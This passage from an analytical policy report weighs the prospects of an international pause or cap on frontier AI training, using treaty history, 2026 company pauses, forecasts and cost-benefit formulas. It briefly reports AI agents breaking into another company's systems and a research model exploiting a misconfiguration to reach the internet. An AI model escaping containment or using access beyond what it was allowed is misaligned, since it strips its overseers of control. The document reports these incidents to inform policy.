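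Hatz replies that most authors don't need AI and nuclear technology to be alike. They use nuclear history as a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and a source of warnings. They can also learn from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Fujimoto and Benz chose the comparison partly because no other field has such a long record of hostile great powers checking on each other when the stakes were very high.

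These are good reasons to study nuclear treaties, but they don't justify using their success rate to predict how an AI treaty would do, because that prediction does depend on the two being similar. Evidence of similarity has to come from narrower arguments such as Baker's, which compares only AI chips with nuclear material.

One warning that applies directly to a cap is the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented after the Second World War. Under the plan, an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted fewer nuclear states.

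Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to data that Finke cites. Because the draft treaty allows existing models to keep running, the country that was ahead when the treaty took effect would keep the better ones. Chinese negotiators could see this as another Baruch Plan, preserving an American lead. American negotiators could object that they were giving up a lead that would otherwise grow, so each side might think it was losing more than the other.

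### Pauses and pledges since 2023

None of the leading laboratories paused when the open letter of March 2023 asked them to.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that it had eased its restrictions to avoid falling behind. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise bound only Anthropic, so the company didn't need anyone else's consent to drop it.

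Companies did pause some training for short periods later that year. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says it then suspended part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic says it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

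OpenAI's pause in frontier AI training resembled the biologists' pause of 1974, in that researchers stated a danger, took a few precautions and then returned to work. But the biologists all stopped together, while OpenAI's competitors were free to continue. Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its pause. Reuters reported the restart in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

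On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the law he proposed the same day, which might make every company wait 60 to 90 days. The law would also let the government block models that failed independent safety tests.

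The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests how much competition limits what a company will do alone, though Amodei may also have left room for bargaining. OpenAI's leaders made a similar point that day when they asked for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Neither company supports a general halt. Amodei called one "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He has commercial reasons to say so, but his opposition matters even if his argument is wrong, because a pause would need his cooperation.

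Governments have promised less than the companies. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

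According to Bessent, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

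Bessent's version covers "major" military operations, a term he didn't define. An officer who approves whatever the computer recommends would arguably satisfy that version. Liao supports the understanding for this reason, but warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the computer unless governments specify which decisions people must make. On the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an international cap unlikely while he is president.

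| Restriction | Adoption | Compliance | Effect | Aim achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Failed | Nobody to comply | None visible | No |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | One company | Hard to judge | Unknown | No, Anthropic withdrew it |
| OpenAI's autumn pause | One company | Yes, by its own account | Eleven days' delay and some repairs | Yes, for the repairs |
| White House accord | Six companies | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say |
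| Trump and Xi's understanding | Two governments, by word of mouth | No means of checking | Unknown | Too early to say |

The companies that stopped did so alone, for weeks at most, and to fix problems that threatened their own operations. Their pauses are weak evidence about a long pause among rivals, because no group of rivals has yet managed to start one.

### How would a pause end?

A moratorium needs a way to end, and arms treaties offer little guidance on how to design one. Finke examined the termination rules of several nuclear treaties, the Washington naval treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Some run for a fixed term, and most let a member withdraw after giving notice.

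Those treaties could work without criteria for lifting their limits because their makers mostly wanted the limits to last. A pause on AI without such criteria could become a permanent ban that some members had never accepted, or collapse when one government lost patience. Its success would also be hard to judge, because nobody could say whether it had lasted as long as intended. The Asilomar conference took only a few days to agree on how recombinant DNA research could resume, but its participants were mostly colleagues who wanted to get back to work.

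Finke shows that each way of deciding when to end a pause has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to check, but it may arrive before AI is any safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A long period without accidents proves little about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could deliberately cause an accident. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to let it decide.

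Technical tests can mislead too. In one trial that Finke cites, people spent 3,000 hours trying to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers, and nobody found a trick that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its restrictions too soon.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume would only have to refuse every proposal and wait. Scher and colleagues prefer restrictions that stay until the danger has passed, which would give the same power to a government that wanted them to be permanent.

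Under Finke's plan, a member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest data-centre construction has taken so far. The notice period is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that starts building. It protects them less against a member that leaves, which would already have data centres and could start training the day the notice ran out.

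## What prior probability follows, and how does it change the case for a restriction?

The prior probability we draw from the five cases depends on how strictly we score them. Under the lenient rule below, a restriction succeeds if those bound by it mostly complied. Under the strict rule, it succeeds only if its aim was achieved, largely because of the restriction itself.

| Restriction | Lenient score | Strict score | Reason for the strict score |
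|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | Yes | No | The conference and the rules might have come about without a pause |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | The Soviet Union prepared germ weapons for war |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | The ozone layer is on course to recover, probably in large part because of the treaty |
| Nuclear test bans | Yes | No | Fallout fell, but the arms race continued |
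| Human cloning bans | Yes | No | Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but hardly anyone was trying |
| Successes | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | |

The strict score for the recombinant-DNA moratorium is the most debatable. If the pause gave the organisers time they needed, the moratorium would count as a strict success, bringing the total to two. Judging the test bans only by the 1963 treaty's effect on fallout would add a third.

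### From a count to a probability

Five cases are too few to put the next restriction's chance of success at 80%, even though four of the five succeeded. By the same method, five failures would have put the chance at zero, implying that no restriction could ever work.

Statisticians often handle small counts with a *beta-binomial* estimate. We assume that every restriction of this kind has the same unknown chance of success, *θ*. Before looking at any cases, we treat every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*). The cases then make some values more plausible than others. If *θ* were 0.9, we would see exactly four successes in five about 33% of the time. If it were 0.2, we would see them less than 1% of the time, so that result counts heavily against 0.2.

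After *s* successes in *n* cases, the weight on each value of *θ* is proportional to *θˢ*(1 − *θ*)*ⁿ⁻ˢ*. The average of *θ* under those weights is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one success and one failure. Four successes in five cases give 5/7, or 0.71, and there is a 90% probability that *θ* lies between about 0.42 and 0.94. One success in five gives 2/7, or 0.29, with a 90% range of about 0.06 to 0.58.

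Using either of two other methods would change these figures by at most nine percentage points, far less than the 43-point difference between lenient and strict scoring. The raw shares are 0.80 and 0.20. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 0.75 and 0.25.

The formula matters more to someone who starts with a lot of other evidence. A person who had already studied ten similar restrictions and found two successes would get 0.41 after adding the lenient scores, instead of 0.71. But their disagreement with everyone else would be about those ten restrictions.

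The 90% ranges are also too narrow, because they treat the five cases as independent. If links between the cases make them worth only two and a half independent cases, as in the earlier invented example, the two estimates move to 0.67 and 0.33, closer to one half.

### Which past cases should count?

The family's chance of finishing their new kitchen on time was 30% or 80%, depending on which kitchens they counted. *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (Hájek, 2007) examines this problem.

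Hájek argues that this problem affects both the definition of probability as a frequency and its main rivals, including versions of the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it affected only the frequency definition. He answers that a probability is always relative to some condition, so 30% and 80% don't contradict each other, because they are relative to different conditions. He concedes that this doesn't settle which of the two the family should rely on.

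The same difficulty arises for restrictions, as the estimates from different samples show.

| Sample and rule | Successes | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cases, lenient | 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.42–0.94 |
| Five cases, strict | 1 of 5 | 0.29 | 0.06–0.58 |
| Scharre and Lamberth's table, including general or large success | 25 of 41 | 0.60 | 0.48–0.72 |
| Scharre and Lamberth's table, only rows marked successful | 16 of 41 | 0.40 | 0.28–0.52 |

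The larger sample narrows the ranges but doesn't show which rule to use. Scharre and Lamberth count restraint as success regardless of what caused it, so the sample's lower estimate isn't a strict score in the sense used for the five cases.

The treaty review by Hoffman and colleagues estimates the average effect of treaties, which can't be turned into a share of successes, so it doesn't fit in the table. But the security treaties in the review had no measurable effect on average, which is a reason to lean towards the stricter estimates for a security treaty.

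But an AI treaty might not belong with security treaties. It would deal with a military danger, but governments would enforce it partly by controlling who can buy chips, and trade treaties did well in the review. The negotiating forum is just as hard to classify. Poirier and Hoffman report measurable effects for treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but none for those negotiated through UN agencies. The small negotiating groups that did better in the review had fewer than about five countries, according to Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The United States and China could negotiate an AI treaty alone, but almost every country would eventually need to join.

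More data can help when someone has to make many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem across many predictions, though they can't solve it for an individual one. A bank that forecasts whether thousands of borrowers will repay can check its forecasts against the results for renters, the self-employed and any other group it can identify. Governments will negotiate very few AI treaties, so nobody can check a forecast about one this way.

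Choosing a reference class takes judgement. If all we know about a restriction is that governments adopted it, a prior of 50% to 60% that it will restrain behaviour seems reasonable. The prior that the restriction itself will achieve its aim should be lower, perhaps 20% to 40%. For a demanding limit on AI, both priors should start below these ranges, because the samples contain many promises that were easy to keep, and AI is more valuable and harder to inspect than most of what they cover. If the limit has only been proposed, the probabilities should be lower still, because it may not be adopted.

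### What forecasters expect

The website Metaculus collects and combines forecasts from the public. Two of its older questions about AI restraint, *US restricts compute before 2026?* and *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, both resolved to no. Its forecasters gave later agreements a small but real chance.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 |
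| They sign a treaty limiting AGI | Before 2030 | 5% | June 2026 |
| Both join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | By 2030 | 16% | August 2025 |
| The same | By 2035 | 25% | August 2025 |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.)

The treaty that "controls or monitors" AI has higher chances partly because a treaty that only monitored AI would count. The forecasts for it are also less reliable, because Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows only 22 people forecasting that question, compared with 144 for the agreement on frontier AI and 110 for the AGI treaty. A month earlier, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) had put the chances of the same treaty at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040.

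All these forecasts came before the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in September 2026, which should raise them a little. They also came before Trump declared his opposition to global regulation of AI, which should lower the ones with near deadlines.

Forecasters think a national restriction is much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, in May and June 2026. The median member of each group gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already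 released the models.

A government can block one release on its own, and other models stay on sale. This is a far smaller step than halting training, so the 50% shouldn't be used as the chance of a pause.

*AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* includes a scenario that shows how much would have to go right for a pause to come about. The United States leads the world towards a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations, ten thousand times the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. In this scenario, China is at least five years behind, and only three groups of companies and the American government can build the next generation of models. China is actually only months behind, so the United States would have far less power to set the terms.

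### Adoption, compliance and aim

A single prior for "success" hides where a restriction is likely to fail. It helps to split the chance into stages:

P(success) = P(adoption) × P(compliance, given adoption) × P(aim achieved, given both).

The example here is an international cap on AI training meant to last ten years. Adoption means the United States, China and the other countries able to train the most capable models accept it by 2035. Compliance means none of them cheats on a large scale. The cap achieves its aim if, during those ten years, nobody builds the kind of system it was meant to prevent. The numbers below are illustrative.

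| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Compliance, given adoption | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Aim achieved, given both | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| All three | 0.6% | 4.5% | 17% |
| Last two only | 12% | 30% | 56% |

The adoption figures roughly follow the Metaculus forecasts. The high figure is generous because it matches the July 2025 forecast for a treaty that might only monitor AI.

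The compliance figures are centred a little below the rate of restraint in Scharre and Lamberth's table because governments would be tempted to cheat on an AI cap and inspectors don't yet have tested tools. They aren't lower still because governments that accepted such a strict cap would presumably be frightened of AI, which would give them their own reason to comply.

Even full compliance might not be enough, because better training methods could allow someone to build a dangerous system without exceeding the cap. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into practice today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Governments are unlikely to act today, so the middle figure is only 60%.

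Adoption is the weakest stage in every column. In the middle column, the overall chance of success is 4.5%. Doubling the chance of adoption would double that figure. If the chance of adoption stayed the same, perfect compliance and a perfect cap would raise it only to 15%.

The chances of success at each stage are linked. A serious accident could make governments more willing to adopt a cap, keep to it and pay for inspections, which would probably raise the chances at every stage. But if negotiators weakened the cap to get more signatures, adoption would become more likely while the cap would be less likely to achieve its aim.

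The product leaves out good outcomes that the restriction didn't cause. For example, if AI progress stalled for technical reasons, nobody would build a dangerous system with or without a treaty, so that outcome isn't a reason to adopt one.

### The break-even point

A restriction with a low chance of success may still be worth having if the harm is bad enough. To see when, let *p* be the probability of the harm without the restriction, *L* the loss if the harm happens, *e* the restriction's efficacy and *C* its cost.

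Without the restriction, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the probability of harm falls to *p*(1 − *e*), so the expected loss plus the cost is *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + *C*. The restriction is worth imposing if the second total is smaller than the first, which happens when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *eL* gives the break-even probability, *p\** = *C*/(*eL*). The restriction is worth its cost if the probability of the harm is greater than *p\**.

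Suppose that the restriction costs 1% as much as the harm.

| Efficacy | Break-even probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 20% |

If a restriction is half as effective, the probability of harm needed to justify it doubles. So two people who agree on how dangerous AI is and on the downsides of a pause can still disagree about whether to pause, because one thinks it would work and the other doesn't.

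The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives estimates of *p* for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. A restriction that costs 1% of the loss would need an efficacy above 0.5 to be worth imposing in the slow case, but only above 0.1 in the rapid one.

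These probabilities are probably too low, because the formula requires the chance of harm without the restriction. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything so terrible happened, so their estimates already include some benefit from rules like the one under consideration.

The same survey doesn't give a reliable estimate of efficacy. The forecasters' chance of catastrophe was 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, which would imply an efficacy of 80% if a restriction could produce that whole difference. But they were comparing two possible futures rather than the effects of a policy. AI might progress slowly because the technology proves hard to improve, which could make it safer in ways that a pause wouldn't. A restriction would also have to succeed in slowing progress, and the historical record makes that doubtful.

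In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes using estimates of *p* to trigger a pause. A public agency would run forecasting models with access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1 to 12 months if the work continued. The government would pause development if the forecast risk rose too high, and allow it to resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for long enough.

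Abaluck doesn't settle what level of risk should trigger a shutdown. He considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable and thinks that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. In the terms used here, the trigger should be *p\**, so the agency can't set it without estimating *e*. Abaluck acknowledges that regulators ideally need to know how much each rule would change the risk, but he relies on simpler forecasts because forecasts of that change would depend heavily on the rule's details. His AI forecasters also need to improve, since he finds that the best models predict about as well as the median member of the public and worse than the best people.

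### Efficacy is not the chance of success

People sometimes put the chance that a restriction succeeds into the formula in place of *e*. This is right only if success removes all the risk and failure removes none.

Suppose a treaty has a 40% chance of halving the risk and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its efficacy is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the treaty costs 1% of the loss, the break-even probability is 5%. Using 0.4 as the efficacy would double the treaty's expected benefit and wrongly lower the break-even probability to 2.5%.

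The error can also go the other way. Suppose another treaty has a 10% chance of removing the risk entirely, a 30% chance of cutting it by 30%, and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its efficacy is 0.1 + 0.09, or 0.19. A base rate built from strict verdicts would count only the 0.1 and miss nearly half of the treaty's value. The Biological Weapons Convention failed on the strict rule, but it may still have deterred some governments that were only mildly interested in germ weapons.

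How well a temporary restriction works also depends on what happens after it ends. Even a ten-year cap that worked perfectly would leave the later danger unchanged unless researchers used the time to make AI safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful cap halves the total risk this century and an unsuccessful one does nothing. Combined with the stage model's chances that a cap succeeds if adopted, these assumptions give the following thresholds.

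| Chance of success, given adoption | Efficacy, given adoption | Break-even probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.06 | 17% |
| 30% | 0.15 | 6.7% |
| 56% | 0.28 | 3.6% |

With the experts' 2% estimate of the danger under slow progress, the cap isn't worth adopting in any row. With their 10% estimate under rapid progress, it is worth adopting in the lower two rows but not in the top one. Uncertainty about whether restrictions work is therefore enough to change the decision, even for someone who fully accepts the 10% estimate.

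The assumed cost matters just as much. If the cap cost 0.1% of the loss instead of 1%, every threshold would fall to a tenth of its value in the table, and the cap would pass in every row even at 2%. People who expect AI to cause human extinction usually think the loss is far larger than any cost, so a low base rate of success won't persuade them to oppose a pause. The low base rate is a stronger argument against a pause for people who expect smaller harms, or who think that delaying AI would cause many deaths by slowing medical progress.

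### The cost of a treaty and the cost of a campaign

The last table deliberately leaves out the chance of adoption. If governments never adopt a treaty, nobody loses products or pays inspectors because of it, so its cost should be weighed against its efficacy *given adoption*.

In an invented example, a harm that would cost $1,000 billion has a 10% chance of happening, and a treaty that would cost $10 billion has an efficacy of 0.15 once adopted. The treaty would save 0.1 × 0.15 × $1,000 billion, or $15 billion, on average, so governments should adopt it if they can. If it has only a 15% chance of adoption, its expected benefit falls to $2.25 billion and its expected cost to $1.5 billion, because governments bear the cost only if they adopt it. A sceptic who instead cuts the efficacy to 0.0225 to account for the chance of adoption, but leaves the cost at $10 billion, would wrongly conclude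 that the treaty costs more than it saves.

Campaigners do have to count the chance of failure, because they spend their money and time whether or not governments agree to a treaty. The value of a campaign depends on how much it raises the chance of adoption. If a treaty has a net benefit of $5 billion and a campaign raises its chance of adoption from 10% to 15%, the campaign is worth 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million. A campaign that costs more than that would be a bad investment, even though the treaty would be a good one.

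Diplomats, like campaigners, lose the time they spend on a treaty that never takes effect. Poirier and Hoffman warn that negotiating treaties can draw attention away from more important initiatives, and they doubt that treaties without enforcement are worth the effort outside trade and finance.

The calculation is different for a national ban. A country that bans advanced AI before others agree bears much of the burden immediately. The calculation should use the national ban's own efficacy, including the chance that it leads other countries to follow. The stage model's figures for compliance and aim can't be used here, because they apply only once all the important countries have joined.

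### When a restriction makes things worse

The efficacy *e* can be negative. If a restriction raises the chance of a harm from 10% to 11%, *e* is −0.1, and the restriction would be a bad idea even if it had no other downsides.

The link between the Convention on the Rights of the Child and more child labour is a possible example. Poirier and Hoffman add that studies associated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less child labour. Neither association proves causation, but together they suggest that a treaty's declared purpose can be a poor predictor of its effect.

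A restriction on AI could raise the risk if careful developers obeyed it and careless ones didn't, or if companies stockpiled chips during a pause and then raced when it ended. Suppose a pause has a 40% chance of halving the risk, a 20% chance of increasing it by half, and a 40% chance of changing nothing. Its efficacy is 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.1, which is half what it would be without the possibility of harm, so the break-even probability doubles from 5% to 10%.

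A greater danger doesn't always strengthen the case for a restriction, either. A higher *p* makes the restriction more valuable if *e* is positive and more harmful if *e* is negative. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous therefore has a particularly strong reason to find out whether a proposed pause could backfire.

The five cases contain only hints of such harm, such as the rush of nuclear tests before the 1958 pause and Asilomar's neglect of weapons. Neither clearly made the world more dangerous overall. But none of the five restrictions required the leading developers of a valuable technology to stop while capable rivals remained unrestricted for long. An AI pause of that kind is the most likely to backfire, and the five cases are weak evidence about it.
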